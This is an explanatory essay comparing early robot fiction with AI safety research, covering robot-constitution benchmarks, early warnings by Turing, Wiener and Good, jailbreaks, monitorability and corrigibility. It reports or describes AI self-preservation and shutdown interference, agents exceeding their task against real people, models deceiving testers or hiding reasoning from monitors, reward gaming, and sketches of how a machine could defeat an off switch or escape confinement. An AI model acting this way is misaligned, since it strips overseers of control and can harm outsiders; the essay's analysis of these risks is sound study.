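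Asimov's First Law was also amended, because a robot that took it literally might refuse to perform life-saving surgery. The amended law has the robot minimise harm instead. Clarke's articles had mentioned a simpler solution, which was to keep robots out of the operating theatre. Minimising harm is also roughly what Jack Williamson's humanoids do when they confiscate the football and the knitting needles, so the amendment allows surgery but risks similar restrictions on everyone else.

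The researchers also repeated each test after telling the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to obey its constitution strictly. This imitates a model that somebody has corrupted, and shows how much guidance the rules themselves contain.

### Machines from fiction take the same test

Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) drew the questions in *SciFi-Benchmark* from 824 works, mostly science fiction films, television and novels, with some non-fiction about AI. They used a language model to recall moments when a machine made an important decision, describe each situation and suggest other actions the machine could have taken. This produced 9,056 questions. Three people labelled answers to 51 of them, from six works including *R.U.R.* and "Runaround". In a question based on the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a ship's computer has killed one astronaut and must decide whether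 to let the other back in.

The main results use the 189 answers on which all the raters agreed. The fictional machines' own decisions matched the raters' wishes 21.2 per cent of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, scored 79.4 per cent with no rules. Its highest score with a constitution was 95.8 per cent, using Asimov's Three Laws with one automatic amendment.

The low score for fiction is weak evidence of how well the writers forecast. Writers choose bad decisions on purpose, because good ones would often end the story. The model also worked from memory and got some plots wrong. Its version of *The Terminator* had the military computer trying to save the planet, but in the film the computer is trying to protect itself. Because the model had already learned the stories, it could also often identify which decisions end badly.

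A model also sorted 13,058 fictional decisions by what went wrong. The most common problem was misread directives, at 14.8 per cent, closely followed by calculations that sacrifice some people for the greater good. Self-preservation accounted for only 5.1 per cent. These figures are a rough guide at best, because they are one model's labels for decisions that a model recalled from fiction, but they fit "Watchbird" and "The Evitable Conflict" well enough.

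The next table compares some of the constitutions on both tests, all with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The tests overlap a little because the ASIMOV Benchmark contains some of the fiction questions.

| Rules | Length in characters | ASIMOV, normal | ASIMOV, reversed | Fiction, normal | Fiction, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 91.0% | 70.9% |
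| The Three Laws, amended once | 650 | 83.0% | 56.5% | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| Nine principles from the AI company Anthropic | 559 | 86.4% | 69.8% | 91.0% | 76.7% |
| 128 rules generated from fiction, amended ten times | 309,457 | 85.8% | 81.4% | 91.5% | 92.3% |

In normal use, the ASIMOV scores are nearly the same whatever the rules. The human raters labelled about 1,140 instructions, so the standard error of a score near 85 per cent is roughly

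√(0.85 × 0.15 / 1,140) ≈ 0.011,

which means that chance alone could move it about two percentage points either way. Asimov's Laws are within that distance of having no rules at all. The comparison with no rules is also slightly unfair, because a model without a constitution has to answer a vaguer question, whether the instruction is desirable. The three words "Do no harm" scored 86.3 per cent, a little above Asimov's Laws. Evidently the model already had a good idea of what harm is, and the rules mostly reminded it to use that idea.

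The hospital cases show the same thing. With Asimov's Laws, Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse than with no rules, at 87.6 against 89.7 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo did slightly better, at 92.0 against 90.6. Both models scored higher with a set of six generated rules than with Asimov's Laws or no rules. But this part of the test has only 163 human labels, so a gap of two points is a difference of only three or four answers.

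The constitutions differ much more clearly when a prompt reverses the model's values. A short rule about harm depends on the model's sense of harm, which has been reversed, but a rule such as "do not leave the fenced area" means the same thing whether the model's values are good or bad. Long, specific constitutions therefore hold up best. A constitution of 128 rules, generated from robot images and amended ten times, had the highest average on the ASIMOV Benchmark, 84.3 per cent. It runs to about 298,000 characters, the length of a short novel. Some of its lead is probably luck, because it was the best of 339 constitutions scored on the same questions.

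Amending Asimov's Laws made them weaker against a corrupted model on both tests. On the fiction questions, one amendment raised the normal score by nearly five points but cut the reversed score by almost 26. This is probably because every exception calls for judgement, and a corrupted model judges badly. For example, "may not injure" is crude, but it leaves such a model less room for harmful interpretations than "minimise harm" does.

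### What a right answer leaves open

*SciFi-Benchmark* draws the bold conclusion from these scores that a broadly capable AI would be unlikely to misunderstand its instructions badly enough to turn the planet into paperclips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has used that example to argue that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still pursue almost any goal. Sermanet and colleagues reply that models choose the sensible answer when asked about the paperclip case.

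That is decent evidence about understanding but weak evidence about conduct, because a machine can identify what people want and still do something else. Asimov's Nestor 10 passed Calvin's first tests by working out what a normal robot would do and copying it, and he would have passed this one too. The researchers list deception and hidden goals among the things their test can't rule out.

The tests also give the model a description of the scene, which a working robot has to produce for itself. To measure the difference this makes, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues built a second version of the ASIMOV Benchmark (*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, 2025). Given a written scene, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic named the likely injury 92.3 per cent of the time on average. When the models were given video instead, accuracy fell by 40 percentage points for OpenAI's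 GPT-5 and by 27 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, though Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost much less.

The models also had to name the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury, which is a timed version of the inaction clause. Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong by 0.75 seconds on average, longer than the weight in Calvin's example would take to fall two metres.

Another part of the test gave each model a rule about its own body, such as a limit of 10 kilograms per arm, and asked it to point to the objects in a picture that it could safely handle. The models pointed to a forbidden object in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases. They could read the rule but often couldn't tell from a picture what was too heavy or would slip out of the gripper. After the researchers trained one of Google's robotics models on only 200 worked examples, it broke the rules less often than every other model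 they tested. These were the leading models of September 2025, and newer ones may well judge pictures better.

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) surveys models that turn pictures and instructions directly into movements, and warns that a safety check can delay a correct decision until it is useless. It also finds that safety tests have fallen behind what the models can do. A novel-length constitution is poorly suited to a robot that has half a second to react. A model that goes straight from picture to movement may also produce no written plan for anyone to check.

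### Can any list of rules be enough?

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues, discusses why people can't just tell AI systems to follow Asimov's Laws. One reason is the familiar problem of defining "harm", since a robot that kept its owner indoors, away from traffic, could harm them too. Longer rules with sensible exceptions partly solve this problem.

Their more serious point is that some failures don't come from the wording. A system may learn to score well on whatever its trainers measure without doing what they wanted. Its goals may drift over time. Companies racing each other may release a system before it is safe. Even a perfect constitution would not prevent these problems, because each affects whether the machine follows the constitution or whether anyone installs it.

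*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) lists three conditions for Asimov's Laws to work: programmers must be willing to build them in, they must be able to do so, and the machine must be unable to get past them by itself. The experiments with constitutions have made real progress on programmers' ability to build in rules. They do little to stop a machine from getting past its rules, and they can't make programmers willing to include them, which was the condition that failed at Hyper Base.

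People who write robot constitutions mostly accept this, and reply that rules are one of several safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Shaping the future of advanced robotics* (2024) says that even good prompts can't guarantee safety. The robots in its office trial also stopped automatically when the force on their joints passed a limit, and every active robot stayed in sight of a supervisor with an off switch.

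Layers of checking help most when they fail in different ways. If a rule-checker and a supervisor each miss one dangerous task in ten, together they miss one in a hundred if their mistakes are unrelated, but the second layer adds nothing if both miss the same tasks. In the office trial, the second layer was a person, who could see what the model had overlooked. Two copies of the same AI model would be more likely to overlook the same dangers.

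Sermanet and colleagues propose a separate "safety brain" that checks every command before it reaches the robot's body. They haven't built one, but they tested the checking step on seven driving situations in which attackers had tricked a model into giving a dangerous command, such as hitting a pedestrian. With Asimov's Laws, including the Zeroth Law, the checker judged five of the seven correctly. After five amendments, it judged all seven correctly. The same model also got all seven right without any written rules when its prompt told it to reason step by step and treat the situation as real. In this small trial, checking the command seems to have mattered more than the rules.

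A checker also needs to be told the truth. If someone tells a robot to deliver a cake but the package holds a bomb, the command as worded breaks no rule. The poisoner in *The Naked Sun* used the same trick with a glass and two robots.

Research in 2026 has kept written rules but tried to make them less rigid. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) assumes that no fixed set of rules can cover every situation. Its robot planner keeps a growing store of rules, a small model selects the ones that apply to the scene, and an inspector adds new ones when it finds a hazard the store doesn't cover. *Refusals That Bend* (2026), a study of when robot planners refuse tasks, gives its planner 63 rules with every request. Several are identical to rules that Gemini generated for the ASIMOV work. In *Emergent Alignment* (2026), a language model uses the Three Laws, in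 Asimov's own wording, to grade answers as ethical, neutral or non-ethical.

A constitution in plain text also solves the problem that worried Clarke, because its owners can read it, argue about it and replace a line. Some rules do need replacing, such as a generated one that told robots to avoid touching door handles "without adult supervision". But an intruder could also change the constitution easily, by deleting a few words from the prompt. Sermanet and colleagues suggest regularly comparing each robot's constitution with an official copy on a trusted server. That would detect an intruder's edit, but not a change ordered by a customer like Hyper Base, which could have had the manufacturer change the official copy as well.

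## Which later AI safety concerns do the stories anticipate, and which do they miss?

While science-fiction writers were inventing dangerous robots, the scientists Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good warned that thinking machines might escape human control. Their warnings are closer to today's AI safety concerns than most of the stories are, largely because the scientists didn't assume the machine would be a strong robot. But the writers reached several of the same problems first, and one writer found the flaw in a remedy before Good proposed it.

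### What the scientists feared

Turing, a British mathematician and a founder of computer science, gave his talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) on a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. He expected that once machines could think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He gave them mental advantages: they would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other.

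*Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another of Turing's warnings from 1951, in which he imagines keeping the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". He argues that people would feel "greatly humbled" even if this worked, but doesn't argue that it would fail.

Wiener, an American mathematician, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he took up the fears of Samuel Butler, a Victorian writer who predicted that machines would come to dominate people. Wiener thought the new machines were much more hazardous than those of Butler's day because the older ones "involved only power", while the new ones could also do some thinking and communicating.

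His evidence was a program that played draughts. It rated each possible move by adding up weighted quantities, such as the pieces it would gain and its freedom to move. Periodically it stopped playing, reviewed its past games and changed the weights to fit the winning games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, such a program could beat the person who had written it. Its programmer also could no longer follow how it reached its decisions.

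Wiener then imagined a learning machine in charge of nuclear weapons. It couldn't learn from real nuclear wars, because humanity wouldn't survive enough of them, so it would have to practise on war games and would learn to win by their rules. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a game gives 10 points for each enemy base destroyed and takes away 1 for each city lost. A war that destroys 12 bases and costs 30 cities scores

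12 × 10 − 30 = 90,

while a truce scores 0. The machine will choose the war. Wiener called this kind of result "a nominal victory on points", won at the cost of everything the country cared about.

An off switch might not help, because a fast machine can finish its task before anyone understands what it is doing. Wiener gave the everyday example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner goes bankrupt because he finds out six months too late that he should have stopped it. Wiener concluded that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want and not "a colorful imitation of it".

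Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, was more concerned with machines that design machines. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he reasoned that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow, ending in either utopia or the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

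Jack Williamson had published a story about almost exactly this remedy twelve years earlier. His humanoids' Prime Directive begins "To Serve and Obey", and they end up confiscating the kitchen knives. Good's later versions were more cautious. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) called such a machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, which he thought was sometimes worth taking seriously. But he opened the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

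*Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) called for an association to deal with the dangers. Good also answered people who planned to switch the machine off, in a passage quoted in lukeprog's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI risk. He wrote that the machine could begin by advising people on who should operate it and recommending that these operators be well paid. It could pick older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. It could also have its opponents ridiculed and eventually imprisoned or executed.

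### A story about self-improvement from 1935

John W. Campbell, who later discussed the Three Laws with Asimov and published "With Folded Hands", described a self-improving machine long before Good did. In his story "The Machine", published in *Astounding* in February 1935 under the pen name Don A. Stuart, people on a planet of the star Sirius build several thinking machines and set one of them to make a better thinking machine. It advances slowly at first, then faster and faster as it improves. The resulting Machine comes to Earth and looks after people so well that they forget how to look after themselves, and it finally leaves for their own good.

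Campbell's Machine therefore recognizes the harm that Williamson's humanoids miss. It also stays kind throughout its redesign, which Good did not assume a machine would do.

Both Campbell and Good assumed that self-improvement speeds up. A toy calculation, which comes from neither of them, shows what this requires. Suppose that the first machine needs two years to design its successor, and that each new machine works twice as fast as the one before. If every design job is equally hard, the jobs take 2, 1, ½, ¼ … years, and the total stays under four years however many machines follow. But if each job is also three times as hard as the last, they take 2, 3, 4½, 6¾ … years, and progress slows down. In general, each job takes

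*r* = *h* / *s*

times as long as the previous one, where *h* is how many times harder the work has become and *s* is how many times faster the designer has become. There is an explosion only if *r* stays below 1. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he gave no estimate of *h*.

### The harms compared

The table pairs six kinds of harm with the early stories that treat them best and with the form each worry takes now.

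| Harm | Early stories | Later concern |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental injury | "Runaround" | Machines that fail to notice physical danger |
| Misuse by people | *The Naked Sun*, "My Robot" | Jailbreaks, which get round a model's safety rules |
| A wrongly specified goal | "With Folded Hands", "Watchbird" | Perverse instantiation: doing the task in a way nobody wanted |
| Deception under test | "Little Lost Robot" | Models that act differently when somebody is watching |
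| Resistance to correction | "The Evitable Conflict", "With Folded Hands" | A lack of corrigibility, the quality of being easy to correct |
| Loss of control | *R.U.R.*, "The Evitable Conflict" | AI takeover, by force or by gradual handover |

**Accidental injury.** Most real robot accidents involve a programmed movement and a person in the way, but few writers wrote stories about this. "Runaround" is closer to the newer problem of machines failing to recognise danger, because the robot Speedy leaves two men at risk without knowing it. When Jindal and colleagues tested leading AI models in 2025, the models usually recognised a danger in a written scene, but some did far worse when shown the scene on video.

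**Misuse.** The poisoner in *The Naked Sun* gets round the First Law by telling each robot a harmless story about its part of the job. People similarly get round the safety rules of language models by disguising what a request is for. In December 2025 the British government reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the institute's testers had found some way past the safeguards of every system they tried. But finding a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's rules, took them minutes in an older model and several hours in a newer one, about forty times as long.

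That is real progress, but someone who finds a universal jailbreak can share it with people who could never have found it themselves. This makes it less reassuring than a lock that takes forty times as long to pick, since each lock has to be picked separately.

**A wrongly specified goal.** Lukeprog's timeline credits "With Folded Hands" with the idea that a machine can follow its rule faithfully and produce a result nobody wanted. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of work on extreme risks from AI, explains the later version of this concern with Nick Bostrom's example of a machine that turns the planet into paperclips. Asking for exactly one million paperclips and then a safe shutdown would not fix the problem, because the machine can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly. It would keep recounting, and it could always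 use more of the planet to do so.

The robots at Hyper Base in "Little Lost Robot" have the same fault, because the First Law sets no minimum risk below which a robot need not act. A threshold would have fixed this, and it would also stop the counting, if the designers thought of it beforehand.

Current evidence makes the crudest form of this worry, that a machine will take its instructions too literally, look less likely. Sermanet and colleagues found that language models choose the sensible answer when asked about the paperclip case, and a model that understands ordinary English is unlikely to think that ploughing is murder, as Sheckley's watchbirds do. Burden and colleagues also question the assumption that the machine always maximises a score, since people have general intelligence and don't obviously behave like that. The worry about scores is now about the training process, as it was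 with Wiener's war-game machine.

Asimov's Nestor 10 deceives Susan Calvin in her first tests by copying the normal robots, down to the timing of his jumps. The story anticipates a later concern about whether AI systems can be reliably monitored. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. It explains that developers commonly use one AI system to monitor another by reading its actions and the text in which it plans them. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, finds that many of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

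A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that models sometimes behave differently when they are being monitored. It also notes that some of the results come from tests in which researchers told the model to control what it wrote down, and that the study has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. Nestor 10 was under instructions too, since Gerald Black had told him to get lost. In both cases, a test can show that a machine is able to hide something, but not that it would have done so unasked.

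Today's researchers started with an advantage over Calvin, because many current models do much of their planning in writing. Calvin could question sixty-three robots and measure how fast they moved, but she had no record of what they were thinking. If Nestor 10 had needed to plan in writing, Peter Bogert could have identified him by reading the plan. AISI's findings suggest that current models' written planning is becoming a less dependable record. Calvin's last test didn't need such a record because it used Nestor 10's extra knowledge to expose him.

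**Resistance to correction.** Asimov gave his robots the Third Law because he assumed that a machine would protect itself only if its makers told it to. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro later argued that almost any goal would give a capable machine a reason to stay switched on, because it can't achieve anything if it no longer exists. It would also have reason to gather resources and to stop people from changing its goal. As Burden and colleagues explain, Bostrom developed the point under the name "instrumental convergence".

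In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", the Machines reason that they must protect themselves for humanity's sake. Susan Calvin approves, but Omohundro and Bostrom later treat the same inference as a hazard.

The usual reply is to reward the machine for accepting shutdown. Burden and colleagues summarise an argument by Nate Soares and others that no simple reward does this well. If the machine gets less reward from shutdown than from carrying on, it will resist. If it gets more, it will misbehave until somebody switches it off. Making the two rewards equal also has a drawback, illustrated below with invented numbers.

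Say that a safe plan is worth 50 to the machine and that being switched off is also worth 50. A reckless plan has an even chance of being worth 90 or 0, so on average it is worth 45, and the machine should prefer the safe one. But if the reckless plan goes badly, the machine can alarm people into pressing the button and collect 50 instead of 0. The reckless plan is now worth

(90 + 50) / 2 = 70,

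so the machine takes the gamble and leaves everyone else with the consequences.

Experiments on shutdown have given mixed results. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, reported that some language models interfered with a shutdown script to finish a set of simple problems. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried a version of the test and found that the behaviour disappeared once the instructions clearly put shutdown first. In further tests, Palisade found that explicit instructions didn't stop every model. Part of the problem was evidently that nobody had made clear enough which of two orders came first, as with Speedy on Mercury.

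**Loss of control.** Čapek's robots take over by force, but only after governments have armed them and factories have come to depend on them. In 1966 Cade, quoted by lukeprog, described how machines could gain control without force. A country that builds a superhuman machine will want its advice on national policy. The advice will be poor if the government restricts the machine's information, but without restrictions the government will have handed the country over to the machine's judgement, and rival countries will feel bound to do the same. Asimov's world government already relies on machines in this way when Stephen Byerley begins to worry about a canal that is behind schedule.

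Nothing on that scale has happened, but AI systems have gone beyond their instructions in ways that affected outsiders. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a small number of runs of one of the institute's cyber-security tests, AI agents with internet access "took sustained action against real people" beyond their task. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened the controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It counts the incident as one of several at different organisations.

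Experts disagree about how far this could go. Forbes Australia reported in November 2026 that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, had told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for scoring well rather than helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

The same month, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan took a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to transform society and to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They take seriously the possibility of AI doing AI research, but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance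 on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

Christiano's three-year figure is a personal judgement that nobody can derive from the incidents so far. Kapoor and his colleagues have good evidence that institutions usually change slowly, but that protects people only while institutions control the pace of change. Much depends on *r* in the calculation above. There will be time to adapt if the difficulty of AI research keeps growing faster than AI's ability to do it. Otherwise, a warning with a short deadline is reasonable even from somebody unsure of the date.

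### What the stories leave out

Most of the robots in these stories have to be physically near people to hurt them, whereas the agents in AISI's test needed only an internet connection. Writers of the time also imagined dangerous machines without bodies but rarely called them robots, so a survey of robot stories understates how much early science fiction anticipated this concern.

The best example is Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe", which *Astounding* published in March 1946. Logics are household machines with a screen and keys, and all draw on shared stores of information. A small manufacturing fault makes one of them, Joe, far more helpful than its makers intended. Soon any logic in town will answer any question, including how to commit a murder without getting caught. The authorities can't shut the system down because too much of ordinary life runs on it, so a repairman has to find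 Joe and unplug it. Although Joe never touches anybody, the story comes closer than anything in *I, Robot* to today's worry about chatbots that explain how to do harm.

Robots in the stories also use persuasion, but usually on one victim at a time. Tasso, the robot in "Second Variety", gains a wounded officer's trust and gets a rocket from him. Nestor 10 persuades a larger group, sixty-two robots, to stay in their seats. Good's scheme for defeating the off switch goes further because it targets public opinion. Asimov's Machines come closest to that, but they manage their opponents through jobs and production figures and don't try to change anyone's mind.

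The stories do less to anticipate the risks of running many copies of one AI model. Adam Link and Robbie are individuals with their own histories, and even the identical Nestors differ in what they have learned. Copies of an AI model all have the same flaws, and a company can run many of them at once, so rare faults matter more. A fault that appears once in a million hours of work will probably never show up in a single robot, which would need 114 years of nonstop work to reach that total, but a million copies working at once would produce it about once an hour.

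Williamson and Sheckley had part of this idea. One brain on Wing IV runs every humanoid, and a mistake by one watchbird spreads to all of them. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) similarly expected machines to exchange information so quickly that whether there was one machine or several would become "a matter of definition". He saw this as an advantage over human committees, but it would also make it much harder for one machine to check another.

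The stories' largest omission concerns where a machine's goals come from. Asimov's engineers calculate the First Law and build it into the brain, Sledge writes the Directive, and the watchbird manufacturers list five conditions. Each of them can identify the sentence that went wrong. Dr Link does train Adam, and Faw-Faw results from forty-four experiments, but neither writer says much about the difference between what the maker taught and what the machine learned.

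Good did expect machines to learn in this way. In his 1965 paper he predicted that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain vast artificial neural networks and would learn from experience by "positive and negative reinforcement", much as a child does. Its teachers might not need to understand meaning in detail, because the network would largely handle it. In 1962 he had said that people tend to call a machine's decision a judgement when its designers don't fully understand the logic behind it, and that reinforcement was likely to produce such decisions. His guess of 1978 for the whole development was too early, but his predictions are a fair outline of how companies build AI models now.

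Training by reward makes a robot's goal hard to inspect. A modern manufacturer might train nursemaid robots like Robbie by rewarding them at the end of each day on which the nursery camera recorded no injury. One robot could learn to keep the child from getting hurt, while another learned to keep the child out of the camera's view whenever there was a chance of an accident. Both would earn the same reward, and because nobody wrote a rule telling the second robot to avoid the camera, there would be no faulty rule to find. The manufacturer could discover the difference by adding a second camera, but only if it already suspected that the robots differed.

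This is a domestic version of Wiener's victory on points, and of Christiano's worry about models that game their grading. It also weakens George Weston's assurance that Robbie's makers had built kindness into him, because a company that trained its robot nursemaids could say only that they had behaved kindly in training.

### Does a dangerous machine need a body?

Some thinkers hold that a machine's strength is unimportant if it is intelligent enough. Burden and colleagues quote Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded a research institute in 2000 to work on safe advanced AI. He expected that the first AI to improve itself beyond human level would have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". A machine that could outthink everyone could get people to act for it, or design whatever equipment it lacked. The metal brain in Hamilton's 1926 story does this, though Detmold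 has to give it its first pair of arms.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued in 1993 that locking such a machine up wouldn't work either. Lukeprog quotes his comparison with a person shut in a house whose jailers think a million times more slowly. While a jailer spent one minute considering a request, the prisoner would have

1,000,000 minutes ≈ 1.9 years

to prepare the next one. Sooner or later, Vinge thought, the prisoner would give some "helpful advice" that happened to open the door. Robbie's ability to bend a steel bar is beside the point in such a contest.

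The argument depends on a machine that far outclasses people, and speed alone may not be enough. A prisoner with two years to think still can't learn what is outside the house without some way of finding out, and thinking faster doesn't speed up an experiment out there. For machines nearer to human ability, the body matters a good deal, because a robot can injure someone without being brilliant or hostile. A misunderstood instruction that would make a chatbot write a bad paragraph may make a humanoid drop a box on somebody. Humanoids can now do some factory work, and their makers want to sell them for homes, so Mrs Weston's fear about Robbie has become a practical question for parents and safety engineers.

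The argument about pure intelligence tends to overlook how robot bodies also affect the larger danger. A machine without a body depends on people to run its power stations, repair its computers and carry out its plans, and some of them may refuse. In Good's account of how a machine could defeat the off switch, it uses persuasion to get well-paid, contented operators, but still treats them as a threat until it has replaced them with robots. In 1962 he had pictured those robots as simple workers that took orders from people, while their "brains" sat in the main machines and stayed in constant communication with their bodies. A main machine that disagreed with the people giving the orders would therefore already be connected to all the robots' bodies.

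## Did the stories help or mislead the people who later worked on the problem?

Isaac Asimov's stories helped persuade at least one engineer to build robots, but there is much less evidence that anyone learned from them how to make a dangerous machine safe. A story can resemble a later concern without influencing it. For example, researchers could easily have started worrying about AI models that deceive their testers without reading about Nestor 10 in "Little Lost Robot". Showing influence requires someone to have said where they got an idea, or to have borrowed something too specific to be a coincidence.

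### What Engelberger and Minsky took from the stories

Joseph Engelberger and the inventor George Devol produced Unimate, the first industrial robot. Engelberger told Westfair Online that he had read everything Asimov wrote and that "it had an impact on what I was doing". He said he had asked himself why he shouldn't build robots, since Asimov had speculated that people could. A newspaper article reproduced in Afflictor's *Isaac Is More Than Just A Whimsical Tribute To Mr. Asimov* also says the stories caught Engelberger's imagination when he was a physics student. It adds that his company later built a prototype robot called Isaac to serve coffee to its directors.

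The first machine, however, came from Devol. Engelberger told Electronic Design that Devol had described his new patent for a "programmable manipulator" over lunch, and that he had replied, "Gee, that sounds like a robot." According to RobotShop's *In 1961, the First Robot Arm Punched In*, the two men had already talked about Asimov when they met at a cocktail party in 1956. Asimov may have made Engelberger a more eager partner, but Devol would have had his patent anyway.

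None of this testimony is about safety. Asimov gave Engelberger a reason to build robots, but Engelberger doesn't mention taking the Three Laws from him, and an arm that repeats a stored program couldn't have followed them. The factories where Robert Williams and Kenji Urada died relied on lockouts and barriers, which didn't come from Asimov's stories.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, did write about the danger. Minsky's 1984 epilogue to Vernor Vinge's *True Names* predicts that people will stop writing detailed programs and will simply tell computers what they want. He saw three risks in this:

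1. The more freedom a servant has to choose its methods, the more likely it is to misinterpret the goal, and its owner may find out too late.
2. People tell themselves that they know what they want and just can't express it clearly, when in fact their wishes conflict.
3. People will be tempted to build machines that keep increasing their own abilities, and "the slightest accident of careless design" could lead such a machine to put its goals ahead of theirs.

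Minsky illustrates the last risk with Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", the computer in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus*, which decides on its own to save people from an enemy they don't suspect, and Arthur C. Clarke's HAL, which decides that people can't properly appreciate the mission they have given it. He illustrates the first risk with much older tales, including *Faust* and "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", and none of his examples come from Asimov.

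Minsky had clearly read Williamson and found him useful, but he states each risk in general terms before he mentions a story. He may have reached the argument some other way and then looked for plots that readers would recognise. The stories would still be useful in that case, because "With Folded Hands" shows what it would be like to live with a misunderstood goal, which is hard to do in an abstract argument.

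Minsky's use of Asimov's word "Robopsychology" is good evidence that Asimov influenced how he thought about conflict inside a mind. In notes on chapters cut from the novel he wrote with Harry Harrison, Minsky (1992) said he planned to use the material in another book, and that "Robopsychology" seemed the only right title for it. He had wanted to show Asimov the drafts because they dealt with the same problem, "how to keep a robot (or person) from going insane", but Asimov was too ill. The robot Speedy has roughly this problem in "Runaround", when two of his Laws conflict.

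People who write rules for robots have borrowed from the stories even more directly. Weld and Etzioni named their 1994 paper after Asimov's First Law, and Google DeepMind gave its office robots reworded versions of his Laws. Both groups took the idea of ranked or built-in prohibitions from him, but they had to work out for themselves how a machine could apply them.

### Where historians of AI risk put Asimov

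The 2012 timeline by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, gives separate entries to Čapek's *R.U.R.* and to "With Folded Hands". Asimov appears only in a "see also" note under Williamson's entry, which points to "The Evitable Conflict", *The Naked Sun* and a later novel, *The Robots of Dawn*. The timeline gives more prominence to two novels from after the pulp era: *Colossus* (1966), in which the American and Soviet governments race to build superintelligent computers, and Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), in which a program fakes its own death to gather power in secret.

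This ranking partly reflects the timeline's focus on new ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe. Most of Asimov's robots endanger one or two people, and his best-known idea is a safeguard. But "The Evitable Conflict" probably deserves its own entry. Asimov published it in 1950, a year before Turing warned that machines would take control, and it describes how they might do so without anyone objecting.

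The early stories did not necessarily influence later researchers, who may have absorbed the ideas from earlier writers or thought of them again. In 2012, when a reader doubted that the timeline had been worth the effort, lukeprog, a well-read specialist, replied that such a history helps to show how often people reach the same conclusions independently. He added that he had seen a remote chance of finding a good idea in the old literature that he hadn't met elsewhere, and that he had found none.

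Burden and colleagues mention Asimov's Laws once, beside *Frankenstein* and Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, as echoes of an old fear that people's creations will turn against them. Their history of the field's early ideas then begins with Turing and Good. The Laws fit oddly in that list, because Asimov promoted them as an answer to the fear. They also write that the risks go far beyond those in "mere cautionary tales of human hubris". That description suits Hamilton's Detmold, who wants to build a mind greater than man's, but nobody in "Runaround" is guilty of hubris, and the trouble there starts when Donovan gives an order too casually.

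### Is a story evidence of anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that fiction is not evidence about what will happen. A small calculation, with invented numbers, shows why. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that household robots will be dangerous, and then sees a magazine story about a robot that kills its owner. Writers like exciting plots, so say that the chance of such a story appearing is 60 per cent whether or not real robots will be dangerous. The reader should now put the danger at

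(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.10,

exactly where it was before. A real accident report is different. If its chance of appearing is 60 per cent when robots are dangerous but only 20 per cent when they aren't, the reader should move to

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25.

Another hundred stories of the same kind should not change the estimate of 10 per cent. But a vivid story may well change it, and so can mislead even readers who know the story is made up.

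In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) explains why fiction tends to err in particular directions. Writers have to entertain to earn a living, and audiences like extremes. Writers are also under pressure to give AI a body, usually a robot's, because readers can picture it, and this draws attention away from algorithms and computer networks. Some groups' stories get little attention, and nobody holds a novelist responsible for a bad forecast.

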